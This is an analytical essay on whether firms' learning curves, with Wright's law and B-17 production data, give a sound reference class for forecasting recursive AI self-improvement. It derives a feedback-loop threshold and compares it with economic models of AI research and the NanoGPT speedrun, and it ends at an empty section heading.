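# Whether Firm Learning Curves Are a Valid Reference Class for Recursive AI Self-Improvement

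## Learning curves in firms and the argument drawn from them

A learning curve is the fall in unit cost, labour hours or defects as an organisation's cumulative output grows. Researchers have found such curves in aircraft plants, shipyards, oil refineries and semiconductor factories. Gains usually come quickly at first and then slow down. Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability point out that firms have improved themselves for a long time, yet none has become far more capable than the rest of the world. They argue that we should expect a self-improving AI to slow down too. The strength of this comparison depends on what a learning curve measures and on how closely a firm resembles an AI system that helps to build its successor.

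### Wright's curve

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding study in 1936. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of a wartime bomber plant, describes what Wright did: he plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence, and got a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales the curve became roughly a straight line, which is the signature of a power law:

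c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(n) is the cost or labour needed for the nth unit, c(1) is that for the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of n multiplies c(n) by the same factor, 2^(−b), called the progress ratio. A progress ratio of 80 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Suppose the first aeroplane takes 1,000 hours of labour and the progress ratio is 80 per cent. The second then takes 800 hours, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The tenth takes about 477, which agrees with the remark in *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) that the tenth aircraft needed less than half the labour of the first. Unit 1,024, after ten doublings, takes about 107 hours. Each 20 per cent cut requires the plant to build as many new aeroplanes as it has built so far, so at a steady rate of production the cuts come further and further apart. The formula has no floor, however,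 so labour per aeroplane keeps falling as long as output accumulates.

The example uses the unit version of the curve, in which n refers to a single aeroplane. Many cost analysts read Wright differently. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1960s thesis, his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. On that reading, an 80 per cent curve puts the average for the first two aeroplanes at 800 hours, so the second takes 600. The unit version goes back to a 1947 study by Crawford. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) name that study and Wright's as the two works that defence cost analysts built on. The choice of version changes the individual figures considerably but has little effect on the curve's general shape.

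Real curves vary in steepness. Hirschmann put the typical progress ratio at 80 per cent where assembly by hand made up three quarters of the direct labour, at 85 per cent where it made up half, and at around 90 per cent where machines did most of the work. He reasoned that people do the learning, so a plant with fewer people has less capacity to learn. The bomber plant Mishina studied had a steeper curve than any of these. The first five B-17s of the main production version, which Boeing delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A standard fit to the monthly data shows hours per airframe falling by 27.9 per cent with every doubling of cumulative output, which is a progress ratio of about 72 per cent.

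Even inside the factory, a learning curve is an imperfect measure of learning, because some of the improvement may have other causes. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright deliberately avoided calling his result a learning curve. Wright's list of causes began with workers' growing proficiency, but it also included fewer interruptions from design changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let a plant employ less skilled labour. Mishina observes that Adam Smith had given almost the same reasons for the productivity of an ordinary pin factory with ten workers, and had attributed the gain to the division of labour, which a large enough scale of production made possible. Learning and scale are hard to separate because cumulative output and the rate of output tend to rise together, as they did at Boeing, which delivered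 five of these bombers in its first month of deliveries and 362 in its best. Using American data from the Second World War, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and the other half to a trend over calendar time.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly. He includes cases in which humans still do nearly all the work and cases in which AI does all of it, whether progress explodes, its speed is only multiplied, or the gains soon run out. This breadth helps separate the question of whether AI helps improve AI from the question of whether that improvement then drives further improvement,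 which people easily confuse.

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that the AI researcher François Chollet later quoted at the start of his sceptical essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an explosion would follow, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

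Good's reasoning explains how one machine could lead to a better one, but not how much better it would be or how much harder the next step would become. Each improvement could be half as large as the one before, in which case the total gain would converge on a modest limit. An explosion in the sense used here requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate rises with capability, without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. It must also carry AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saw this gap and, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself.

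Nobody has watched a self-improving AI run its full course, so predictions about one often draw on similar cases. A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict a new case that is taken to belong with them. For example, the delays of earlier railways are often a better guide to how late a new railway will open than the engineers' plans. But the method only works if the new case belongs in the class, and most cases belong in several. A self-improving AI is like a firm in some ways and like a scientific field or a piece of software in others. It can also be compared to a new species with a better brain. Yudkowsky often compares humans with chimpanzees, which leads to very different expectations than starting from a firm such as Boeing.

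### The sceptical argument

With firms as the reference class, the argument runs:

1. Firms improve themselves. They learn to make their products with less labour and at lower cost, and they rework their own methods.
2. They use the gains to improve further.
3. No firm has set off an explosion. Improvement has slowed down or run into limits.
4. A self-improving AI is similar to a firm in the respects that matter.
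5. So we should expect its improvement to stay bounded.

"Bounded" has to mean something fairly weak here. Wright's formula has no floor, so learning curves are evidence only that improvement slows. At most, they support the claim that improvement will not accelerate in a self-sustaining way. The argument is also inductive, so all four premises could be true and the conclusion false. Any forecast from past cases has this weakness, so it is not a fault in itself, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the fourth premise.

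The second premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Wright's data cover the labour and cost of successive aeroplanes, but not what the company did with the hours it saved. A plant could follow an 80 per cent curve perfectly while paying out every saving to its shareholders. Whether improvement accelerates depends on how much gain each round of reinvestment produces, which a learning curve alone does not measure.

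The learning-curve version of the argument is a reconstruction. The sceptics discussed below make a broader claim about organisations, or about civilisation as a whole, and do not base it on Wright's curve. Adding the curve supplies numbers and a large body of data, but it also narrows the claim, since building a known aeroplane in fewer hours is a much smaller achievement than becoming more intelligent.

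### Organisations as intelligences

The economist Robin Hanson had already imagined a self-improving firm, UberTool, in 2008, during a dispute with Yudkowsky over which analogies bear on AI. MIRI later published the dispute as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A 2012 post by Benthall on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, most directly identified organisations with self-improving intelligences. Benthall defined an organisation as a group of coordinated people together with the information technology they use. Economists model organisations as having preferences, and organisations have great power to reach their goals. They also work to improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying analytic software and computing power, and paying for AI research. Benthall concluded that many organisations already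 have more than human intelligence and actively try to increase it.

The post leaves out the rest of the argument. Its title is reassuring, but Benthall ends by saying that the same reasoning should make us worry about powerful organisations with inhuman motives. Readers had to supply the inference from "organisations improve themselves" to "AI will stay bounded", and some did so in the discussion. One participant granted that organisations recursively improve themselves all the time, but saw an upper limit on how far they had got. Benthall took this as agreement on the main point and said that the remaining question was whether the limit for organisations lies well below the limit for AI. A third participant objected that any agent will have improved by only a finite amount so far, and that Google had come a long way without yet stopping. This is a good objection, because a record of finite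 past gains cannot by itself show whether a process has reached its ceiling or is still under way. The third premise therefore has to rest on the slowing of improvement.

Much of the discussion was about diminishing returns. One commenter on the post argued that organisations suffer from them severely and are therefore a poor model of AI. Another thought that all distributed systems do, including computer clusters, because each added processor brings extra overhead, and gave this as one reason not to expect a singularity. One engineer replied that when a task splits into independent pieces, the overhead of a well-designed system grows only slightly faster than the system itself, so a builder could use up the planet's resources before expansion stopped helping. A sceptic answered that the problems themselves are the obstacle, because many AI tasks belong to a class for which the required computation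 is widely believed to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He conceded that typical cases often have structure a clever method can exploit.

The most useful remark in that exchange was that diminishing returns means each unit of input yields less than the one before. Output can still grow exponentially if inputs grow fast enough, and by some measures science has had diminishing returns throughout the centuries of humanity's greatest advances. Evidence of diminishing returns in firms therefore does not show that growth must stop. It matters more for a self-sustaining acceleration, because the process itself has to produce the extra input.

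A comment in an online reading group came closer to the numbered argument. Its writer reasoned that if some corporations are more intelligent than individuals, they should be able to design better corporations, which should design better ones still. Yet consulting firms, which study business methods for a living, have undergone no such cascade. The writer offered three possible explanations: intelligence may not be general enough, corporations may have no more general intelligence than people do, or the real designer of corporations may be something larger, such as the market or the surrounding culture. Only the first carries over straightforwardly to AI. If corporations are no smarter than their members in the relevant way, they never met the condition in Good's argument, and the absence of runaway improvement among them is no evidence against it.

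### Chollet and civilisation

Chollet's precedent for self-improvement is civilisation, of which firms are small parts. In his 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that intelligence depends on its situation and that our environment, rather than our brain, is now the bottleneck. He held that most human intelligence lies in tools and culture, and that civilisation "is already self-improving, and has been for a long time". In an interview on the AI Podcast, he added that scientific progress is not exploding, and treated the growing number of published papers as a sign of how many resources science consumes. Another part of the argument is that coordination gets harder as a system grows. As aqsalose summarises it in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the links between the parts of a system multiply much faster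 than the parts. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tested Chollet's reasoning step by step and did not try to prove that an explosion will happen. Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that our world has regularities, so its problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. Some methods can therefore be more general than others in our world, which is the only one where generality matters. For example, a rule that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of heads does well with one particular coin. A rule that estimates the chance from past tosses soon does nearly as well with that coin and far better with most others.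 A human can also spot patterns that a simple count misses, such as strict alternation.

He answered the claim that our intelligence is stored in our civilisation with the example of Go. Human players inherit a vast stock of past games and learn from masters. AlphaGo Zero had neither, yet after three days of playing against itself it played far better than any human. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a learner must always learn from accumulated culture. But Go has exact rules and every game has a clear winner, which made practice very easy, and AI research has neither advantage to the same degree.

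One of Yudkowsky's minor points helps the sceptics. He thought it unimportant whether an intelligence consists of one agent or a hundred, so long as it behaves coherently from the outside. Anyone who agrees cannot dismiss firms as a reference class merely because they are collectives, and would have to base any objection on what firms are made of.

### Skulls and warehouses

Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, raised this objection in a conversation quoted in Benthall's post. He said that organisations do not match humans at every task. Some beat the median person at drilling for oil, but they are not usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. More importantly, they consist of humans and share human limitations. Their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, "whereas you can have an AI that is the size of a warehouse".

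AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, breaks the same idea down using Nick Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind because they do well at work that splits into pieces small enough for one person, such as designing every component of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

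Benthall replied to the point about skull size that an organisation also thinks with its computers, and that many organisations already have a warehouse full of them. This answers the point about size, but it does less for the sceptical argument, because the computers that firms owned in 2012 mostly calculated and stored things while people did the inventing. Once computers take over the work of designing better computers and software, the firm is itself an instance of recursive self-improvement and no longer an independent precedent for it.

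Firms and AI differ in two other ways that Muehlhauser's point about size does not address, and both bear directly on the fourth premise. First, learning curves describe a fixed product and task. Lafond and colleagues state Wright's law for a given model of aeroplane in a given plant, and Boeing's figures come from a period when the basic design of the B-17 had stopped changing. AI developers keep changing the product, which is itself a tool for making the next one. Second, a firm such as Boeing could train its riveters, rearrange them and give them better jigs, but it could not change how their brains learn. The corresponding parts of an AI system are its training method and its weights, the numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned, and developers can change both.

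## The feedback loop inside a learning curve

Wright's formula relates the labour needed to build an aeroplane to the number the plant has already built, however long that took. To tell whether improvement speeds up, we also need to know how fast the plant gains experience, which depends partly on how productive it already is. If the same workers need fewer hours for each aeroplane, they finish more each month and gain experience faster, which raises their productivity again. So an ordinary factory already has a feedback loop, and we can work out how strong it is.

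### From productivity to experience and back

The derivation below is original here, though every step is elementary. Let N be cumulative output. Let A be productivity, meaning units built per hour of labour, on a scale where the first unit counts as 1. Labour per unit falls as N to the power −b, so productivity rises as

A = N^b

Now suppose that new units arrive at a rate that depends on productivity:

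dN/dt = k × A^φ

The constant k covers the size of the workforce and the hours it works. The exponent φ measures how strongly a gain in productivity speeds up the accumulation of experience. If a fixed workforce spends all its time building, weekly output is hours worked times output per hour, so φ is 1. If the customer wants exactly ten aeroplanes a month, the plant uses its gains to cut hours, and φ is 0. φ can exceed 1 if lower prices raise demand so much that the firm hires more people, but the growth then depends on extra staff and is no longer self-sustaining.

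Productivity changes only because N changes, so the chain rule gives

dA/dt = b × N^(b−1) × dN/dt

Since N equals A^(1/b), the term N^(b−1) equals A^(1 − 1/b). Putting this and the rate of arrival into the equation leaves productivity as the only variable:

dA/dt = b × k × A^(1 − 1/b + φ)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is b × k × A^(φ − 1/b). This rises with A only if φ is greater than 1/b, that is, if φb exceeds 1.

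The product φb is the loop gain, the share of a proportional improvement that comes back after one pass round the loop. Suppose a better jig makes a plant with an 80 per cent curve and a fixed workforce 1 per cent more productive. Output rises by 1 per cent and, in time, cumulative output is also 1 per cent higher than it would have been. This first pass adds 0.32 per cent to productivity, the second about 0.1 per cent and the third about 0.03. Because the gains keep shrinking, the total settles near 1.47 per cent, about half as much again as the jig's direct effect.

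With φ at 1 and b at 0.32, cumulative output grows as time to the power 1.47 and productivity as time to the power 0.47. Productivity therefore roughly triples when the elapsed time increases tenfold. Without the feedback, it would grow as time to the power 0.32 and roughly double. The feedback helps, but the percentage growth rate of productivity still falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so in the tenth year it is a tenth of what it was in the first.

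The same result holds for the plant in the earlier example, whose first aeroplane took 1,000 hours, if it has 1,000 hours of labour a week. Going from 512 aeroplanes to 1,024 takes about 61 weeks, going from 1,024 to 2,048 takes about 97, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 takes about 156. Each doubling requires twice as many new aeroplanes as the previous one, at 80 per cent of the labour each, so it takes 1.6 times as long. The doublings would come closer together only if the progress ratio were below 0.5, meaning that unit cost fell by more than half each time cumulative output doubled.

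A firm can still sustain a constant percentage growth rate if it keeps adding workers. If the workforce grows by 10 per cent a year, the same curve eventually gives productivity growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. A firm's long record of steady improvement may therefore be due to a growing workforce, and does not show that the loop would sustain the same growth without it.

### How steep measured curves are

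Firms' measured progress ratios mostly fall well short of the threshold. In their classic 1984 survey, Dutton and Thomas plotted the results of more than 100 studies. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, gives their range as 55 to 108 per cent. Ratios above 100 per cent mean that unit costs rose as output accumulated. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies portfolio theory to investment in technologies, reports that the vast majority of Dutton and Thomas's values correspond to a 5 to 40 per cent fall in cost per doubling. That is a b of roughly 0.07 to 0.7.

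The table applies the fixed-workforce equation to several progress ratios. The third column shows how long each doubling of cumulative output takes, as a multiple of the time the previous doubling took.

| Progress ratio | b | Time per doubling | How productivity grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (shallow end of the usual range) | 0.07 | 1.9 | time to the power 0.08 |
| 80% (typical for assembly by hand) | 0.32 | 1.6 | time to the power 0.47 |
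| 72% (Boeing's B-17) | 0.47 | 1.44 | time to the power 0.9 |
| 60% (steep end of the usual range) | 0.74 | 1.2 | time to the power 2.8 |
| 55% (steepest in Dutton and Thomas) | 0.86 | 1.1 | time to the power 6.3 |
| 50% (threshold) | 1 | 1 | exponentially |
| 45% (hypothetical) | 1.15 | 0.9 | to infinity in a finite time |

Even the steepest curve in the survey stays below the threshold, but its effects could still be large. If a plant kept to a 55 per cent curve with a fixed workforce, its productivity would rise by about 80 per cent between the tenth year and the eleventh. This would not be a self-sustaining acceleration, because the percentage growth rate would keep falling. A steep estimate from a limited run of production is also a poor reason to expect such growth. But the example shows that a loop gain somewhat below 1 is compatible with very large changes, which sceptics who argue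 only that the gain is below 1 tend to overlook.

Some published estimates are steeper still. Many of those by Dosi and colleagues put the exponent b above 1, though Pueyo (2019) thinks other factors distort them. He reviews the evidence in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* because his argument depends on whether b is below 1. If it is, learning cuts the cost of a unit more slowly than production grows, so learning alone cannot reduce an economy's total resource use while its output keeps growing. He finds exponents below 1 in the other sources he reviews, including 331 analyses in a 2010 work by Weiss and colleagues.

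An estimate of b is in effect the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative output rises. Suppose unit costs fall by 6 per cent a year because materials get cheaper, while cumulative output grows by 4 per cent. A researcher who fits a learning curve to these figures will get a b of about 1.5, even though nobody in the plant has learned anything. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies and found that Wright's formula did about as well as assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Cumulative output grows fairly smoothly and exponentially for many products, so the two rules give nearly the same predictions. Researchers therefore cannot use the usual data to distinguish a strong loop from a weak one combined with an outside trend that lowers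 costs.

This uncertainty mostly makes acceleration in firms less likely. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed only about half of the wartime fall in costs to experience. If the same held for a plant with a fitted b of 0.32, the exponent in the loop would be about 0.16, and productivity would grow roughly as time to the power 0.19, apart from the outside trend. Researchers can also underestimate b, but they would have to have done so by a factor of three for ordinary plants to have had an accelerating loop, and the known sources of bias give little reason to think they did.

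### The same condition in a model of AI research

A model of AI progress leads to a condition of the same form. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than the sense used here. They use the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output from a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same.

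Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described innovation as the product of research labour and the existing stock of technology. Here the technology is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the training compute to reach a given level of capability. Past progress can make the next improvement easier, because researchers build on it, or harder, because they have already found the easy improvements. Progress accelerates without more researchers only if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed ever more research effort.

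AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, which can do more of the research on algorithms. To estimate the strength of this route, the economists combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into a single quantity called research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

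The return to research is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort, divided by 1 minus the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the efficiency already reached. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In a learning curve, b takes the place of the return to research. This mapping is this report's own, not Cunningham and colleagues'. It treats the flow of new units, dN/dt, as research effort. The equation for dA/dt given earlier makes improvement proportional to that flow, so the numerator of the return to research is 1. The same equation contains A^(1 − 1/b), so the elasticity with respect to the productivity already reached is 1 − 1/b. Subtracting this from 1 gives a denominator of 1/b, so the return is b. The other two terms in the AI condition together give the response of effort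 to efficiency, which in the factory is φ. The condition φb > 1 is therefore the AI condition with a factory's quantities substituted in.

A plant with an 80 per cent curve has an elasticity of about −2.1 with respect to its own past progress. The feedback through faster output adds 1, bringing the total to −1.1. In this sense, a factory's past improvements make further ones much harder to find, and the greater speed of a fixed workforce recovers less than half of the loss. Showing that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an acceleration, because the feedback from faster output might be strong enough to outweigh that effect, though in firms it is not.

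A model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), which Ord describes in his Forethought paper, is even closer to the factory. They assume that AI can do research as well as a human, so AI research labour equals the compute given to research times how efficiently AI uses it. If compute stays fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the research labour, much as doubling productivity doubles the output of a fixed workforce. The model has one exponent for how much researchers get in each other's way and another for how quickly ideas become harder to find. If researchers don't get in each other's way, the model has the same form as the fixed-workforce equation, with 1/b as the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use the research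 to become more intelligent.

The last row of the table and the more explosive versions of Davidson and colleagues' model imply that a system reaches infinity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real system. Something would stop the process first. Such an equation could still describe much of the rise correctly, so its impossible endpoint is no reason to dismiss it.

### Units of output are not research effort

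An important weakness of the mapping is that production and research effort can have quite different returns, even though they occupy the same place in the equation. A plant builds aeroplanes to sell, and whatever its workers learn by building them is largely a by-product. People or machines do research to find improvements. Building a thousand more copies of the same bomber may therefore yield far less learning than a month of well-chosen experiments.

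Cumulative output may not be the right measure of a firm's experience. Lapré lists two alternatives, calendar time and the highest rate of output the plant has reached so far. Mishina proposed the second because a plant that is raising its output has to solve problems it has not seen before. Only two studies have compared all three measures, Mishina's on bombers and another on tyre cord, and the highest rate worked best in both. Two industries are limited evidence, but if the finding is right, the loop in a factory with a fixed workforce is weaker than the derivation suggests. An improvement raises output to a new record, which leads to a smaller improvement, and the process soon settles down. The plant could then build aeroplanes for years without meeting any new problems, so its productivity would stop rising instead of creeping upwards.

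A similar problem arises if plants learn mainly from defects. Lapré cites a study by Li and Rajagopalan in which the cumulative number of defective units explained learning better than the number of good ones. A plant that learns this way learns less from each unit as its defect rate falls. If defects per unit halved whenever productivity doubled, a fixed workforce would produce defects at a constant rate however productive it became, and φ would be 0 instead of 1. AI research may be different, because researchers can look for harder problems once their systems stop failing on the old ones, whereas a production line has to wait for faults to occur.

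Another study makes the gap between production and research look smaller. Lapré reports that Sinclair and colleagues (2000) found signs that past output mattered because it indicated how much the firm would sell in future. Expected sales affected the return on research and development, and so the projects the firm chose, and those projects produced the savings. On this account research caused the improvement, but output is a poor measure of how much research there was. The value of b then combines the return to research with the firm's willingness to pay for it, and nobody can recover the return from the curve alone.

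So a b of 0.32 is not an estimate of the return to AI research, and the survey of progress ratios cannot supply one. The form of the condition still carries over from factories to AI, and it limits how the differences between firms and AI can matter. AI developers keep changing the product, they can redesign the learner, and they can copy know-how exactly from one machine to another. Each of these can produce an acceleration only by raising b, the gain from each proportional increase in experience, or φ, the extra experience that comes from each gain. A constant speed advantage raises neither. If an AI system did everything ten times as fast as a firm, k would be ten times as large and the system would go through the same slowing curve in a tenth of the time. Speed could contribute to an acceleration only if it kept rising with capability, in which case it would be part of φ. Starting from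 an 80 per cent curve and a fixed workforce, b would have to rise from 0.32 to above 1, or φ from 1 to above 3.1. Smaller increases in both would also be enough, such as a b of 0.6 with a φ of 1.7.

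## Why learning on a fixed product slows

A fixed product is the obvious explanation for why further improvements in a factory become so hard to find, because people who repeat an unchanging task eventually use up the easy ways of doing it better. The factory's weak feedback loop does not explain the difficulty. If the fixed product is the cause, AI developers might avoid the slowdown by changing what they make.

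### Why better methods become rarer

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained learning curves as the result of random search through a fixed population of possible methods. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, work through the mathematics, starting with a single step in production. Suppose that the step can take anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely. Workers try new methods at random and keep one only if it beats the best so far. After t attempts, their best method takes on average

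100 / (1 + t) minutes

That is 50 minutes after one attempt, 10 after nine and 1 after 99. Getting from 10 minutes to 1 takes 90 more attempts, ten times as many as the workers needed to reach 10. One new method in ten beats a 10-minute method, but only one in a hundred beats a 1-minute method. A successful attempt still halves the time on average, but it also halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

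The result is a power law with b equal to 1, the threshold for a fixed workforce. Most products improve far more slowly. McNerney and colleagues' explanation is that the parts of a product depend on one another. A factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt may also have to change its packaging and floor plan, and may lose there what it saves on transport. In their model, a change to one part gives new random costs to a group of d parts, including the part itself. The firm keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls. The exponent then becomes

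b = 1 / (γd)

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single part are, and equals 1 in the example above. The table extends the example to groups of linked parts, whose maximum times are equal and add up to 100 minutes. It shows the chance that a new attempt beats the best total so far.

| Best total so far | One independent part | Two linked parts | Three linked parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
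| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 222 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,778 |
| 1 minute | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 222,222 |

Cutting the time from 10 minutes to 5 halves the chance of another success when there is one part, but cuts it to an eighth when there are three linked parts. Three linked parts give a b of one third, close to that of an ordinary 80 per cent curve. The total number of parts in the product does not affect b in the long run.

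In real products, some parts are linked to many others and some to only a few. McNerney and colleagues found that the parts that are hardest to improve eventually dominate the cost. If there are only one or two of these, the cost falls in large steps separated by long waits. A long period without cost reductions is therefore weak evidence that a product has reached its limit, because its makers may be stuck on one of these parts.

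The model understates how fast a product can improve, for two reasons. It assumes that designers try changes blindly, and McNerney and colleagues expect that an intelligent designer would do better by drawing on science and past designs. It also keeps the links between parts fixed. If a designer separated three linked parts so that each could change without affecting the others, b would rise from a third to 1 without any change in how anyone learns. This is a large effect if the theory is right, but McNerney and colleagues only propose comparing the designs of real products with their rates of improvement, and do not make the comparison themselves.

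### Ceilings and new products

In Muth's theory, cost reduction eventually stops because the population of possible methods is fixed. Other economists build a ceiling directly into their equations. Jovanovic (1995) describes a popular form, given here with different letters:

dq/dt = s × (c − q)

Here q is a worker's productivity, c is its ceiling and s is the speed of learning. Suppose a worker starts at 50 units a day, has a ceiling of 100 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week. Daily output rises by 5 units in the first week and by only 0.4 in the twenty-fifth. It can at most double, however long the worker practises, whereas Wright's curve has no such limit.

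Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argued from history that such ceilings are real. Europeans used a harness that choked their horses for millennia, and all that practice did not lead them to the much better one that the Avars brought in the sixth century. Young also cites Head's study of the British steel rail industry, which found no statistically significant learning in the last 25 of its 50 years of data. Young's broadest evidence is China, where the population rose enormously in the 600 years after the Sung dynasty while technology almost stood still. If the learning curve had no cap, technology would have kept improving as the workforce grew. Politics could account for much of the stagnation, so the steel rails are better evidence of a ceiling, though only for one product.

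If every technology has a ceiling, a producer can keep improving only by moving to new ones. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a producer who loses some expertise with every switch, and more when the new technology is less similar to the old one. The expected drop in productivity can stop the producer from switching at all, so a very experienced firm may stay with an old technology that a newcomer would skip.

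The size of the drop depends on how much experience carries over. Suppose the earlier plant, which needs 107 hours per aeroplane after building 1,024, changes to a new model on the same 80 per cent curve. If half of its experience carries over, the new model starts at about 134 hours. If only a tenth does, it starts at about 225, and the plant has to build some 920 of the new aeroplanes to get back to 107. That is a modest loss for a plant that has lost nine tenths of its experience, because the last nine tenths had reduced the hours relatively little. The plant also improves quickly again after the switch, because it is back on a steeper part of the curve.

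In Young's model, invention and experience depend on each other. Advanced goods eventually take less labour for the same benefit, but they start out worse than mature goods, and the further they are beyond society's experience, the worse they start. Steamships were slower and less reliable than sailing ships on long voyages in the mid-nineteenth century, and did not outcompete them on every route until the 1880s. In 1869, more than a century after Watt invented the separate condenser for the steam engine, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2 per cent of the primary power in American manufacturing. Experience closes this gap, but workers learn only from making goods that still have room for improvement, so learning stops without new inventions. If invention gets too far ahead of experience, the speed of learning sets the growth rate, and subsidies for more invention don't raise it.

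Firms as a whole therefore do not face a fixed task, even though Boeing's B-17 plant did for much of the war. Carmakers and chipmakers replace their products every few years, and some of what they learn carries over. Young gives older examples of skills carrying over. Clockmakers' skill with gears helped them build early industrial machinery, and craftsmen who had cast church bells went on to cast better cannons. Learning curves for whole industries already include the effects of such changes. McNerney and colleagues fit power laws to the price histories of transistors and photovoltaic cells, which manufacturers have redesigned many times. The new designs helped keep prices falling, but the percentage drop per doubling of output did not keep growing.

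Firms have always been free to make something else, but they lacked a way for each new product to make the next one proportionally easier to invent. This weakens a common reply to the sceptics, that firms slowed down only because they kept making the same thing.

### A fixed target in AI research

AI research also has something close to a fixed product. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants compete to train a small language model to a set accuracy at predicting text as fast as possible, using the same eight graphics processors. They can change almost anything about the training method. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

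The NanoGPT speedrun record improved quickly and then slowly, as on an ordinary learning curve, but many of the early gains came from catching up with existing research. According to the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July. Contributors made training 15 times faster in about eight months and then took another 14 months to double its speed. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques that contributors imported from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing work and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. Most of the imports came early. Other researchers had already done the work of developing them, so the early part of the curve makes learning look easier than it was.

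In a later analysis of the same contest, METR (2026) estimated how much human work each improvement took. Up to about the 19th record, a 1 per cent speedup cost around $200 of labour. After that it took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,500, and stayed near that level while training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. On an 80 per cent learning curve, by contrast, doubling productivity takes 8.6 times as much cumulative experience, so the last 1 per cent gain would take 8.6 times as much work as the first. METR found the stable cost surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

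The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records, and on an AI model that judged the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. The two sources agreed only weakly on individual records. The contest also drew on outside research. By METR's earlier classification, only a third of the records since January 2025 rested on ideas invented in the contest. The contributors also attributed the stable effort to their own tools and intuitions, which improved as ideas got scarcer. Even on a fixed target, returns can hold steady for a while if new ideas and better tools arrive fast enough. The target also had plenty of room for improvement. In their paper on the economics of self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

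### Agents and low apples

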